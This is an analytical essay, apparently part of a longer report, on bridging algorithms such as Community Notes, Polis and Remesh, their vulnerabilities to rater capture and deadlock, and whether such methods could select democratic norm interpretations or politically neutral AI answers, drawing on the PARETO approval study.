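| | Intercept iₙ | Slant fₙ | Predicted rating from the larger camp | Predicted rating from the smaller camp | Average over all raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note X | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.66 |
| Note Y | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.9 | −0.3 | 0.66 |

For Note X, the larger camp's figure is 0.1 + 0.5 + (1 × 0.1) = 0.7. No one can give a rating of −0.3, but the formula can produce figures below zero, and we can read this one as near-certain rejection.

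A rule based on average ratings cannot distinguish between the two notes. The bridging rule shows Note X, whose intercept is above 0.40, and leaves Note Y marked "needs more ratings".

Averaging the two camps' predictions, with equal weight for each camp whatever its size, gives 0.6 for Note X and 0.3 for Note Y. Subtracting μ from each average gives the note's intercept. Because this score weights the camps equally, the larger camp gains nothing by bringing in more of its own members, provided the model places them correctly.

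But averaging the two camps can let a note pass even when one of them would rate it poorly. For example, a Note Z with an intercept of 0.45 and a slant of 0.4 has a predicted rating of 0.95 from the larger camp and 0.15 from the smaller one, yet it clears the threshold and stays within the limit on slant. X's other tests might stop it, but in this simplified setting the intercept alone does not guarantee cross-partisan agreement. A developer that promises such agreement should also check each camp's approval separately.

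### Two readings of the certification norm

In the third test case, a county board member wants an agent to help postpone the certification vote. Suppose the developer asks the public to rate proposed interpretations, and 80% of the raters lean Democratic.

One proposal, the "deadline reading", allows the agent to help the member request records and postpone the vote, as long as the board can still certify on time and the public statement does not present unproven allegations as fact. Another, the "court reading", requires the agent to refuse, because complaints belong in court after certification. If the deadline reading has the same numbers as Note X and the court reading has the same numbers as Note Y, Democrats like both but prefer the court reading, while Republicans reject the court reading. The two proposals have equal averages, but only the deadline reading passes.

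Republicans might propose a mirror image of the court reading, under which the agent helps with a delay whenever a board member doubts the count. With an intercept of 0.2 and a slant of −0.6, this proposal would average −0.06 among these raters and lose any ordinary vote badly. Its bridging score would still be 0.2, the same as the court reading's, because the lopsided turnout helps neither side's proposal.

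These numbers are invented, and perhaps no reading would pass with real ratings. Two differences from Community Notes also limit how much of the method applies here.

The first is what people rate. Whether a note helps readers understand a post is a narrower question than whether an AI should obey a rule. The mathematics does not depend on the word "helpful". *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025), a project with Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders, used the same model with "agree" votes. The wording of the question still matters a great deal. Given Krishnarajan's findings, it would probably be better to ask raters whether they would accept the rule when an official of the other party makes a request than to ask simply whether the request violates democratic norms.

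The other difference is the amount of data. Even the small 2022 dataset had 7,088 notes and 3,261 raters after the first filter. A model specification might need only a few dozen interpretations of democratic norms, far too few to place thousands of people reliably on a line. The developer could first have people rate several hundred political statements and estimate their viewpoints from the ratings, or it could ask which party they support.

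### Inferred or declared camps

Polis infers its camps by placing participants on a plane according to how similarly they vote, then sorting them into clusters. On Remesh, a platform that the United Nations used for peacebuilding in Libya, organisers usually specify groups such as Israelis and Palestinians beforehand.

Inferring viewpoints from ratings means people don't have to disclose their politics, and it can pick up divisions that party labels miss. But the camps then depend on what participants happened to rate. Bertani and colleagues warn against treating the inferred viewpoint as a direct measure of ideology, since it may reflect other kinds of disagreement. In Twitter's own surveys, nearly 80% of Democrats found the notes selected by the model helpful, but only about half of Republicans did. Republicans still liked them better than notes chosen by the old 84% rule, by about ten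 percentage points, so the inferred division partly matched the party divide.

Declared camps are easier to audit than viewpoints inferred by matrix factorisation, which few people can check. Anyone can check, for example, whether 60% of registered Republicans approved a text. But a registration is easy to fake, independents don't clearly belong to any camp, and whoever chooses the camps gains some of an arbiter's power. For disputes between two established parties, declared camps seem the better basis for a final decision, because the losing side must be able to verify the result. Inferred viewpoints are more useful earlier, for finding promising texts among hundreds.

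Once the camps are fixed, Polis scores a text by multiplying their approval rates, while Remesh uses the lowest rate. Blair, de Raaij and colleagues show in *The Structure of Bridging* that these methods can favor different texts. Suppose 100 people are split into camps of 70 and 30, and 60 of them approve a text. Remesh's score is highest when 60% of each camp approves, which means 42 supporters in the large camp and 18 in the small one. Polis's score is highest with 30 supporters in each camp, which is everyone in the small camp but only 43% of the large one. The lowest rate is better for choosing norms, because a norm needs acceptance on both sides and the product can favor a text that most of the larger camp has not accepted.

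### One line or several

Placing people on a single line of opinion works tolerably where two parties dominate, but it can mislead in places like Scotland. Labour and Conservative voters there disagree on taxes, but most of them oppose independence, which the centre-left Scottish National Party supports. If a model had learned its line from disputes about taxes, a text ruling out another independence referendum could look like a bridge between left and right, although nationalists would see two rivals joining forces against them.

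Wojcik and colleagues used one dimension because their dataset was small and a second added little, but they expected to add more as the programme grew. X still uses one. When Andreou and Sirivianos refitted the model to 212.9 million ratings, a second dimension improved predictions about a quarter as much as the first had, measured on ratings not used to fit the model. A third added almost nothing. They interpreted the first dimension as left versus right and, more tentatively, the second as trust in institutions.

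They also looked at notes that had many ratings and barely divided left from right. Among these, X had published 71.5% of those that divided raters least on the second line, but only 11.7% of those that divided them most. Adding the second line to the model would not by itself have led X to publish the rest, because their intercepts were low with or without it. It would have shown that raters at one end of that line supported them, whereas the one-line model records only weak appeal.

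In these data, notes about elections split almost entirely along the left–right line, so disputes about certifying elections apparently don't depend on trust in institutions. This modestly supports using a single line for those disputes, at least where most ratings come from places with American-style party politics. If a developer used two lines, it would have to decide whether a text must bridge both, which is stricter than the present rule, or just one, which is looser.

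### Bridging every division at once

Blair and colleagues object to relying on any single division into groups, because it may miss others that matter. They instead use each statement in the pool to divide the participants. To score a statement x, they split the participants into those who approve of another statement y and those who don't, measure the approval rate of x in each group, and combine the two rates into one number. They repeat this for every y and average the results. They call this kind of score a mean split function.

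One step is to measure approval of x separately among voters who approve y and voters who don't. In a group of six, for example, voters 1, 2, 3 and 4 approve x, and voters 1 and 5 approve y. Of the two who approve y, one approves x, a rate of 1/2. Of the four who don't, three approve x, a rate of 3/4. The lower rate is 1/2, and the product of the two rates is 3/8.

Blair and colleagues prove that mean split functions are the only scores that satisfy three axioms:

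- Additivity: if two sets of statements are pooled, the score for the whole is the average of the scores for the parts, weighted by the number of statements in each.
- Anonymity: only the pattern of votes matters, not who cast them.
- Homogeneity: replacing every voter with the same number of identical copies leaves the score unchanged.

The axioms don't specify how to combine the two rates within each split, and Blair and colleagues recommend two ways. "Pairwise disagreement" adds up how often each pair of people who approve statement x differ on other statements, so approval from two habitual opponents counts for more than approval from two allies. The "p-mean" can be adjusted to range from the overall approval rate to the lower of the two groups' rates. In tests on real votes, both gave more stable rankings than the Polis method when many votes were missing, as is usual in online consultations.

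Additivity is the worrying axiom here. In a hypothetical case with two parties of equal size and ten comparison statements, one statement divides the parties perfectly and the other nine each split both parties in half. Everyone in one party and 10% of the other approve of a partisan text, and these approvers are divided evenly between the two sides of each of the nine unrelated splits. Each split is scored by the lower of the two sides' approval rates, so the text scores 0.55 on those nine and 0.1 on the party split, an average of 0.505. A text that half of each party approves scores 0.5 on every split. The partisan text wins narrowly because the party split, which matters most for democratic norms, makes up only a tenth of the score.

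Anyone who can add statements to the pool can therefore reduce the weight given to the party divide, perhaps without meaning to. A developer could limit the comparison statements to contested political questions, but people could dispute the choice of questions. Mean split functions look more useful for finding unexpected common ground than for deciding whether the parties have agreed.

### What a high score leaves open

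Above all, the score does not measure truth. Wojcik and colleagues point out that large groups may rate a misleading note as helpful because it fits what they already believe, and they ran separate survey experiments to test whether the selected notes informed readers. A high score is a better reason to accept a norm than to accept a factual claim, but interpretations of norms also depend on facts. The deadline reading, for example, depends on a county being able to postpone its vote by several days without disrupting recounts or the state's own certification. Approval from both parties cannot make that true, so the developer should ask election officials before anyone starts rating.

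The score also doesn't show that the raters represent their camps. On X, the most active tenth of raters supply 61.5% of the ratings, according to Andreou and Sirivianos. A developer could avoid much of this problem by drawing raters at random from each party and giving everyone the same number of texts to rate.

A vague text such as "protect fair elections" might also score well just because it is vague. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) tested for this in four Polis consultations, scoring each statement by the lower of two groups' support, and found no significant link between ambiguity and bridging in any of them. This is mildly reassuring, but participants in a consultation have less reason to write evasively than party negotiators who need a text both sides can sign. One safeguard would be to have people rate each interpretation together with two or three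 worked cases, including what the agent would do when the county board member asks for help.

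## How has Community Notes coped with capture and deadlock?

Community Notes has operated through two American midterms and a presidential election, and its volunteers tend to challenge posts by their political opponents. No other bridging system has worked under so much partisan pressure for so long. X publishes the notes, the ratings and the scoring code, so outsiders can check the results.

### Where raters agree

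People share a post less once a note appears under it. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), written entirely by people who work on the programme at X, cites two academic studies of this effect. In one, reposts fell by 46% after a note appeared. In the other, notes reduced the spread of misleading posts by 62% on average and roughly doubled the odds that the author would delete the post. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) points out that researchers agree less about the effect in a post's first hours and on posts by influential users.

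Notes reduce reposts much less when they arrive late. *Auditing the Auditors* cites a finding that posts get about 50% fewer reposts if the note arrives within 12 hours, but less than 10% fewer if it arrives after about 48. In *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) report that half of the notes X displayed in early 2025 appeared more than 15 hours after the post. At least half of those notes therefore missed the 12-hour window.

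Raters agree most easily when no political camp has a stake in the claim. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that 39% of notes about scams, fraud and impersonation received the "helpful" label, more than three times the rate for all notes. In *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election* (2026), the researcher Renée DiResta writes that the programme also works well on AI-generated images, out-of-context videos and miracle cures.

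Community Notes sometimes works on politics too. In the United States, notes that cited a professional fact-checker did better than average, and did best when a right-leaning contributor wrote them. X displayed 27% of those notes, compared with 18% of the notes by left-leaning contributors. Most people who cite fact-checkers lean left, so perhaps a note persuades more widely when its author relies on a source that the author's own side tends to distrust.

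### Notes without a verdict

Most notes never get a verdict. In *Briefing*, DiResta (2026) and the staff of Indicator, a publication about digital deception, reported that 88% of notes were stuck at "needs more ratings" in October 2026, a share that had hardly changed in three years. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found a similar share in the 1.9 million notes written by March 2025. Of the notes that called a post misleading, X displayed 12%, labelled 3% "not helpful" and left 85% without a verdict.

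Bouchaud and Ramaciotti also tested whether the scale on which X's algorithm places raters and notes is political. They separately estimated users' politics from the members of parliament they follow, then compared these estimates with the algorithm's scale. The scale matched the main political divide in all 13 countries they studied. About 95% of notes under posts by Republican members of Congress fell on one side of zero, and about 95% of those under Democrats' posts fell on the other.

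The algorithm finds the correct divide and withholds notes that only one side supports. Elections bring out this divide more than almost anything else. In four recent elections, X displayed a smaller share of election notes than of all notes written in the same weeks.

| Election | Share of election notes displayed | Share of all notes displayed |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | 6.9% | 14.7% |
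| United Kingdom, 2024 | 8.2% | 10.9% |
| France, 2024 | 12.8% | 16.8% |
| Germany, 2025 | 8.6% | 11.9% |

X rarely displayed notes on posts by prominent partisans on either side of American politics. Of the posts for which someone had proposed a note, X displayed one on about 3% of Elon Musk's and fewer than 0.1% of those by Kamala Harris's campaign.

These gaps don't prove that the programme loses good notes, because people may write worse notes about elections. Settling the question requires a claim that is plainly false and a set of notes that plainly say so.

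### Sixty notes in Los Angeles

Los Angeles held its mayoral primary on 2 June 2026. The following night, the Associated Press updated its automated results feed in two steps, a minute apart. The first added about 24,000 votes for a group of candidates that included the incumbent, Karen Bass, and Nithya Raman. The second added votes for the group that included Spencer Pratt, a prominent conservative challenger. Across both steps, Pratt gained 21,870 votes, more than either Bass or Raman. But somebody took a screenshot between the two steps, and posts began to claim that Pratt had received none of 24,000 new ballots.

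The rumour spread as Pratt slipped from second place to third. A Republican member of Congress repeated it, Musk boosted accounts making the claim, and it reached President Trump. It was easy to check because the county had published its results. Bill Essayli, the Trump administration's federal prosecutor in Los Angeles, reviewed the official records and said every candidate had received votes in every update.

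DiResta downloaded the notes on 10 June and found 60 on 29 posts, which together had about 25 million views. X displayed none of the 60 notes. Fifty-one correctly said the claim was false, citing sources such as the county's results page, and eight said it was true.

AI did not resolve the deadlock. Bots had written 13 of the notes without human help, and those stalled with the rest. Engadget's *X's latest Community Notes experiment allows AI to write the first draft* (2026) describes another X tool, Collaborative Notes, in which X's AI model Grok drafts a note and users improve it through ratings and suggestions. On the original viral post, the tool's first version confirmed that the screenshot was real but failed to identify the claim as false. Later versions were accurate, but raters did not agree on those either.

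The bridging rule kept the eight false notes off the posts, which a simple majority among the rumour's audience might not have done. But DiResta objects that the rule treated true and false notes alike. She argues that a camp that strongly wants to believe something can in effect veto a basic correction. She chose this single case because the programme had failed, but it fits the low rates for election notes in all four countries.

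### Too few ratings, or real disagreement?

X gives the label "needs more ratings" both to notes that hardly anyone has looked at and to notes that hundreds of people have disagreed about. More raters would help with the little-seen notes but may do nothing for the disputed ones.

Miller and colleagues found that 54% of the notes with this label in June 2026 had fewer than the ten ratings a note needs in practice to be displayed. The other 46% had enough ratings but still no verdict. If 88% of all notes are unresolved, roughly two in five notes get enough ratings but not enough agreement. That estimate is rough because the two figures come from different months, Miller and colleagues left out deleted notes, and a note's ten ratings might all come from the same camp. Some notes may also have few ratings because of disagreement, since volunteers can ignore a note they dislike.

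*AI Writers on Community Notes*, by the R Street Institute, an American think tank, treats the shortage of ratings as the main problem. Between September 2025 and March 2026, X displayed 18.0% of the notes written by AI and 8.9% of those written by people. Among notes that got a verdict, 88.8% of the AI notes and 68.5% of the human notes were successful. R Street infers that pointing raters towards the most successful writers could nearly double the number of notes readers see.

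This assumes that the unresolved notes would do about as well as the resolved ones. But raters were able to agree on the resolved notes, so their success rate is a poor guide to how a note about a disputed count would do. The Los Angeles notes had plenty of ratings, but nearly all were deadlocked according to NoteTracker, a Toronto Metropolitan University dashboard that separates neglected notes from deadlocked ones.

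### Capture by raters

Raters who vote down a note they know is helpful, in order to protect their own side, are trying to capture Community Notes. Their ratings look the same as sincere rejections, which X intended the procedure to allow, so Truong and colleagues created artificial data in which they knew every rater's motives. They simulated 10,750 raters and 20,000 notes, matched the pattern of ratings to the real one, gave each note a true level of helpfulness, and ran X's published algorithm on the data.

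Once bad raters made up about a fifth of all raters, they could suppress every helpful note of the political slant they targeted, without affecting notes of the other slant. The share needed to suppress 90% of the targeted notes fell from 19% to 5% as honest raters became more polarised and chose notes more by political slant. X's filter removes raters who often disagree with the final labels. It worked against small groups of bad raters but failed against large ones, because a large enough group changes the labels.

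The algorithm also made many mistakes when every rater was honest, withholding more than 40% of the helpful notes in most of the simulations. Much of this seems to come from having too few ratings. In a smaller test, 2,000 raters with no political camps each rated all 2,000 notes, and the algorithm withheld only 1.3% of the helpful ones.

A few people supply most of the Community Notes ratings, so an attack might need far fewer people than the simulated fifth of X's raters, which would be more than 200,000. Nudo, Nemmi and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperactive Minority Alter the Stability of Community Notes*, found that the most active raters are also the most polarised, and that the top tenth leans Republican. They reran X's algorithm without the ratings of the most active people. Leaving out ten people removed 4,587 of the 152,565 displayed notes, or 3%. Leaving out 10,000, about 0.8% of all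 raters, reduced the overlap between the old and new lists of "not helpful" notes to 69%.

This is evidence that Community Notes depends on these people, not that they abuse it, since they may be doing honest work that nobody else does. Nudo and colleagues removed only the most active raters, so we can't tell how many labels would have changed if the same number of ratings had been removed at random.

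Indicator found what may be the first documented case of systematic political manipulation of Community Notes, in the 2024 British general election. Five accounts worked together to protect tweets by the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, and by other Conservative accounts. They voted down 97% of the corrective notes on those tweets and posted their own notes saying that no correction was needed, sometimes in identical words. Visible notes on these 84 tweets disappeared more often than usual. Some of the five accounts' attempts to protect tweets failed, though, and some of their arguments were correct. Two of the accounts were active almost only during the election, and nobody knows who ran any of the five.

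Five people can be a large share of one note's raters, even though they would be a negligible share of a million raters. By March 2025, the median note had 26 ratings. Notes on a prime minister's tweets probably attract many more, but the simulated percentages still look much less far-fetched for a single note than for the whole platform.

### X as the main author

The company that runs the procedure can also capture it. X opened Community Notes to AI writers in September 2025. At first, eight AI accounts wrote between 5% and 10% of the notes visible each day, according to an analysis reported by Columbia Journalism Review. By September 2026, six accounts that X itself runs were writing 55% of all notes rated helpful, according to DiResta and her co-authors at Indicator. It was unclear that X operated most of the successful bots until its engineers published their paper on the system, which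 they call the Community Writer.

X replies that the Community Writer only proposes notes. Human raters decide which notes appear, and they apply the same rules to every writer. Users influence which posts it covers by requesting notes. The Community Writer uses the same public interface and quotas as outsiders' bots, and X has published its code. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (Li, De and colleagues, 2025), a paper by X staff and academics, had already proposed that AI and people both write notes but only people judge them. Keith Coleman, a vice president at X, told Indicator that the growing number of AI notes on display shows that people value them.

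The June figures support part of this defence. The Community Writer produced 41% of proposed notes and 52% of displayed notes, while using only 22% of raters' work. People still covered subjects that AI did not. On 30% of the posts with a displayed note, no AI had proposed one.

DiResta and her co-authors think X has taken back much of the power it had given users. X's bots drafted about 240,000 notes in June to get about 3,600 displayed, and few outsiders could afford to draft that many. About 9% of X's submissions succeeded, counting the notes it deleted. Other leading bots did about as well and some prolific human writers did better, so quality alone does not explain X's lead. DiResta runs a bot of her own, and *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (DiResta, 2026) describes the obstacles it faces, including official election websites that block automated visitors and posts on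 X that it can read only if she pays.

A subtler problem is that the Community Writer's design probably steers it away from the questions that divide the camps, because notes on those questions usually fail. X's engineers trained the system, which is the largest writer on the platform, to predict which notes raters will approve. One component drops posts that seem unlikely to end up with a displayed note, others reject weak drafts, and another can delete a note after as few as three ratings if failure looks likely. This filtering does save volunteers a lot of wasted effort.

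Raters can only choose among the notes that have been proposed. On 42% of the posts with a displayed note, no person had proposed one. Miller and colleagues think this is because people were content with the AI's version. People may also have stopped writing notes where a bot usually writes one first.

X cannot display a note that raters reject, so it has not captured the programme outright. But it writes most of the notes that people see and sets the rules for judging them. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti point out that the threshold and penalties determine how much disputed material stays without a note.

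### Proposed repairs

One of X's own safeguards may have backfired by pushing raters in the minority to conform. Since September 2022, users have had to earn the right to write notes by giving ratings that match the labels the notes eventually receive. *Auditing the Auditors* compared ratings before and after the change and found that the share of raters in the smaller camp fell from 41.6% to 36.2%, while those who remained moved towards the centre. Among 1,202 people who rated notes in both periods, the correlation between a rating and how well the note fitted the rater's viewpoint fell from 0.79 to 0.53. The paper concludes that people in the minority began to rate as they expected the majority to. The rule may not be the only cause, since Musk bought the company in October 2022 and the programme grew quickly afterwards, but it is a plausible one because the correlation fell among the same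 people.

Researchers have suggested better ways to decide whose ratings count. Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026), in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, add one number for each rater to the scoring formula:

predicted rating = μ + iᵤ + ρᵤ·iₙ + fᵤ·fₙ

Goyal and colleagues' revised model lets a number, ρᵤ, vary between raters, whereas X's present model sets it to 1 for everyone. It is higher for raters whose ratings closely follow a note's estimated helpfulness after adjusting for their leniency and viewpoint, and those raters have more influence on the scores of other notes. On 45 million ratings from the six months before the 2024 presidential election, the method needed 26–40% fewer ratings to reach the same accuracy. When Goyal and colleagues added coordinated attacks to the data, the scores of the targeted notes moved 8–39% less than under X's model. They acknowledge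 that a rater could build up a good record and then use it against a few targets, and that a large group could shift the estimates on which everyone's record depends.

*Auditing the Auditors* proposes to weight raters by stability instead. The program predicts each rating, measures how much the rater's actual ratings vary around the predictions, and gives more weight to people who vary less. Someone who consistently disagrees with the majority therefore keeps their influence. Goyal and colleagues distrust this kind of weighting because a pure partisan is also very consistent. The objection seems right for a system meant to measure quality. Either method might produce verdicts sooner where the camps already agree, but neither is likely to produce one in a case like Los Angeles.

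X could also pick raters at random and assign notes to them, which would curb hyperactive raters and stop five allies from gathering to rate notes on the same tweets. Truong and colleagues' simulations offer indirect support, since the algorithm was hardest to manipulate when raters were not polarised and did not choose notes by their slant. Random assignment could ensure only the second condition. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti also cite research in which politically balanced groups of ordinary people judged misinformation much as professional fact-checkers did. The drawback is that X would have to pay or persuade people to rate a huge number of notes they hadn't chosen. Nudo and colleagues mention a cheaper option, a cap on how much any one person can contribute.

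### Meta in the 2026 midterms

The midterms were the first nationwide vote since Meta dropped its professional fact-checkers in the United States. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta's election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren't always fact checks*, collected 6,519 notes that Meta displayed in the month before the election. About a quarter concerned American politics. Some corrected claims by politicians, whose posts Meta had not allowed its fact-checkers to flag. But raters also agreed to approve many notes that gave unnecessary context or opinions and corrected nothing.

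Meta publishes only the notes that succeed. Mantzarlis therefore could not say how many political notes failed, or whether they failed because they got too few ratings or because raters did not agree. Meta's Oversight Board said in March that the company had promised to release data comparable to X's, which would include rejected notes and individual ratings. Without those data, nobody outside Meta can tell whether the programme is working or has been captured.

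### From checking facts to interpreting norms

The deadlock over the Los Angeles notes was a failure because the county's records showed which notes were right, but a deadlock over how to interpret a norm may be the correct result. Norms bind because people share an acceptance of them, so if one camp objects, a procedure is right to withhold approval. The 88% figure therefore doesn't predict how often bridging would fail with norms. The gap between election notes and scam notes is more informative. Nearly every disputed democratic norm concerns who wins power, so a developer should expect its proposals to fare more like election notes than scam notes.

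Many interpretations also depend on facts, though, as the certification case depends on evidence of irregularities. Raters who could not agree that Spencer Pratt had received any votes will not agree on such evidence in the week of a close election. An interpretation should therefore specify in advance what counts as evidence, such as a court filing or a discrepancy in the county's own records. The losing side may still reject the evidence, as many people did with Essayli's statement, but its own members would have approved the test before anyone knew who would lose.

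The shortage of ratings would be much easier to fix. X has to judge thousands of notes while posts are still spreading, but an AI developer could spend months collecting ratings. If 2,000 people sampled from both camps each rated 30 interpretations, the developer would have 60,000 ratings, and any remaining deadlock would reflect real disagreement rather than a lack of ratings.

Weighting raters by quality is a worse fit for norms than for notes. Goyal and colleagues defend unequal influence by arguing that Community Notes gathers information and is not a vote. Consent to a norm is much more like a vote, so the weighting, like X's filter, could discount people whose acceptance the procedure needs.

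Capture would be more tempting, because a sentence in a model specification matters far more than a note on one post. It would also be harder to notice, because there would be no official count to check a suspicious result against. A developer would need to publish every proposal, including those that failed, and each camp's votes on it, as X does and Meta does not.

It should also let the camps submit their own drafts. A developer would probably use AI to write most of the proposals, as X now does. A system trained to win approval could fill the list with harmless texts that don't cover redistricting or court seats. All of these might pass with support from both parties, and the model would still have no guidance when the legislative aide asks for a map.

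## Can opposing camps approve the same AI answer?

A developer can also show the opposing camps what its AI wrote and ask whether they approve. People can judge an actual answer without imagining how a model will apply a sentence in its specification, and they may agree about the answer even if they disagree about the issue.

Stray (2025), in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, defines neutrality as "maximum equal approval." Under this definition, an AI should respond to a controversial topic with the answer that the largest possible share of each side would say fairly includes its view, and that share should be the same on both sides. Stray, a researcher at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, sees this as a measurable version of Wikipedia's "neutral point of view" policy.

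Some facts ought to change people's minds, so a neutral AI shouldn't be defined as one that changes nobody's mind, even though that definition would be simpler. Stray cites a 2024 experiment in which political conversations with language models moved people's voting intentions towards Joe Biden by up to two percentage points. A developer could train that effect away, but a model trained never to change anyone's vote would have to hide relevant facts, argue against them or lie.

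### Choosing among candidate answers

Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, put the definition into mathematical form. For a question x and an answer y, the approval scores of the two sides are s₁(x, y) and s₂(x, y), each between 0 and 1. An answer is on the Pareto frontier if no other answer would raise one side's score without lowering the other's. The method picks the answer on the frontier with the smallest gap between the scores:

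y* = arg min |s₁(x, y) − s₂(x, y)|, over all y on the frontier

Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether states should redraw congressional districts between censuses, and the developer tests four answers on supporters and opponents of the practice. The scores here are invented.

| Answer | Supporters' score | Opponents' score | Gap | On the frontier? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for redrawing | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.30 | Yes |
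| The case against | 0.48 | 0.74 | 0.26 | Yes |
| Both cases, at equal length | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.04 | Yes |
| A polite refusal | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | No |

The refusal has no gap, but both sides prefer the answer that gives both cases, so the refusal is not on the frontier. Of the remaining three answers, the one that gives both cases has the smallest gap, so it wins.

One could also compare the ratio of the scores, or pick the answer whose lower score is highest. In theory, the choice of measure makes no difference. Stray and colleagues expect the frontier to be an unbroken curve, because small changes in wording shift approval only slightly. If each side has some answer that it likes better than the other side does, the curve crosses the line of equal scores exactly once, and all three measures pick that point.

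With only a few answers, the measures can disagree. A fifth answer that scored 0.67 with supporters and 0.65 with opponents would have a gap of only 0.02, so it would beat the two-sided answer on that measure. Yet it would score 0.05 lower with opponents and only 0.01 higher with supporters. The lower-score rule, which Remesh also uses, would keep the two-sided answer and again seems the better choice for norms.

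### The PARETO study

Stray and colleagues tested their definition on 20 issues that divide Americans over values, such as abortion, gun control and deportation. They published the results as a dataset called PARETO. For each issue, they took ten questions from Reddit posts, some neutral and some heated. GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and Llama each answered every question in about 150 words without further guidance. GPT also wrote an answer for each side and a balanced answer that gave each side one paragraph of equal length. This produced 1,600 answers, eight for each of the 200 questions.

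The researchers then recruited 7,434 Americans through Prolific, a paid survey site. The places for liberals and moderates filled within days, but the team had to raise the pay to attract enough conservatives. Each participant stated a position on four issues and read one answer about each, without knowing which model wrote it. They then rated their agreement with seven statements about each answer, such as "I approve of this AI response". The 208,152 ratings run from 0 ("strongly disagree") to 1 ("strongly agree").

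| Kind of answer | Conservative side's approval | Liberal side's approval | Share of issues where it was the most equal answer on the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 | 60% |
| Claude's default | 0.64 | 0.70 | 10% |
| Gemini's default | 0.62 | 0.69 | 15% |
| GPT's default | 0.60 | 0.72 | 15% |
| Llama's default | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0% |
| Grok's default | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0% |
| Conservative case | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0% |
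| Liberal case | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0% |

On every issue, at least one kind of answer scored above 0.60 with both sides. The best answers on school vouchers and hate speech reached 0.70, while abortion and health care were harder.

Four of the five defaults pleased liberals more on average, and GPT's leaned furthest, but on school vouchers and hate speech most defaults did better with conservatives. Grok's averages for the two sides are almost equal, partly because it leaned liberal on some issues, such as abortion, and conservative on others, such as deportation. It reached the frontier on only 5% of issues, because another answer nearly always pleased one side more without pleasing the other less.

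In both camps, approval of the balanced answer was on average less than 10% lower than approval of an answer that took the participant's own side. The drop was much larger on a few issues, including abortion, where conservatives' approval fell by 26%, and moving police funding to social services, where liberals' approval fell by 14%. Stray and colleagues attribute these larger drops to people disapproving of the other side being included at all. When participants were asked about the statement "This AI response is fair", the average drop was at most 2%, so the wording of the question matters here too.

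A score of 0.60 is an average rating, not the share of people who approved, and "neither agree nor disagree" counts as 0.5. A side's score would be 0.60 if only 40% of its members agreed that they approved and the rest were neutral. Even the balanced answer scored below 0.75, the score a side would give if every member simply agreed. That may be good enough for a chatbot, but it is weak evidence of the acceptance that a democratic norm needs.

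Each of the 1,600 answers also received only about 19 ratings from both sides combined, so Stray and colleagues averaged over the ten questions on each issue. They showed that a kind of answer can satisfy both sides, but not that any particular answer did.

Participants rated balanced answers very negatively in only 4% of evaluations, against 7% for the defaults and 14% for one-sided answers. An AI sorted the comments that came with these low ratings and found complaints of false balance in 10% of those about balanced answers, or roughly one in every 250 evaluations of balanced answers. One participant insisted that school vouchers had no second side. Complaints that the balanced answer was one-sided were far more common, appearing in 45% of the comments. This may partly be what psychologists call the hostile media effect, in which people with strong views see even-handed coverage as biased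 against them.

### Can any answer be neutral?

Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* that no answer can be truly neutral. A moderate position is still a position, and doing nothing favours whichever side is already stronger. Nobody can fully verify that an answer was meant to be neutral or foresee all its consequences. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) adds that Rawls gave up on neutrality of effect because institutions such as schools inevitably make society more favourable to some views than others.

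Fisher and colleagues still think neutrality is worth approximating, and they describe eight ways to do it, all with drawbacks. Refusing to answer is clear and treats all views alike, but it doesn't help the user. Presenting every reasonable view is more informative, but someone must decide which views are reasonable, and weak claims may look as credible as strong ones. A system that mirrors each user's leanings gives people what they want but shields them from opposing views.

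Maximum equal approval withstands most of this objection. Stray and colleagues accept that an AI probably cannot avoid taking some view unless it refuses to answer. They see the purpose of neutrality as keeping a source of information that both sides trust, and a survey can measure whether they do. They also reply to the worry that treating two sides equally preserves an imbalance of power between them. Equal scores give a small camp as much weight as a large one, which would help a legislature's minority party in the redistricting case.

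The choice of sides is harder to defend, because PARETO has two per issue and many disputes have more. Stray and colleagues suggest a statistical method that finds the main positions in a population. If an answer has room for k positions, the method guarantees representation to any like-minded group that makes up at least 1/k of the population. Guaranteeing representation to a view held by 5% of people would therefore require room for 20 positions, which would make a chatbot's answer far too long. Supporters of minor parties could be left out, as they are when two parties strike a bargain.

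Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) reports on about 148,000 texts that six models wrote on 107 issues. The models favoured no single party in Sweden's multiparty system and mostly ended up near the political middle, except for Grok, which deviated on migration, crime and gender. But the middle is also a political position, and comparing texts with party positions doesn't show whether voters on the left and right would approve of them.

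### Accuracy and avoided topics

Stray and colleagues asked about values, such as whether to tax carbon emissions, and left out questions of fact, such as whether the climate is changing. They expect their method to reward accuracy anyway, because each side will object to the other's misleading arguments, but they haven't tested this.

The false rumour about Spencer Pratt's votes in Los Angeles is a reason to doubt the method. Raters could not agree on a true correction of it, and an answer that gave the rumour its own paragraph might have won more equal approval from opposing camps than one that called it false. The method is therefore much better suited to deciding whether county boards should be allowed to postpone certification than whether a particular county miscounted.

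Bridging can also make disputed subjects less visible. *Bridging in Social Media Feeds Censors Controversial Topics* (Milli, Thorburn and colleagues) studied 70 million links shared on Facebook. A simple bridging rule improved the quality of the websites at the top of the ranking, but it could also push down links about controversial topics. If a developer ranked all its proposed norm interpretations in one list, rules against political violence might fill the top places and anything about redistricting might rank low.

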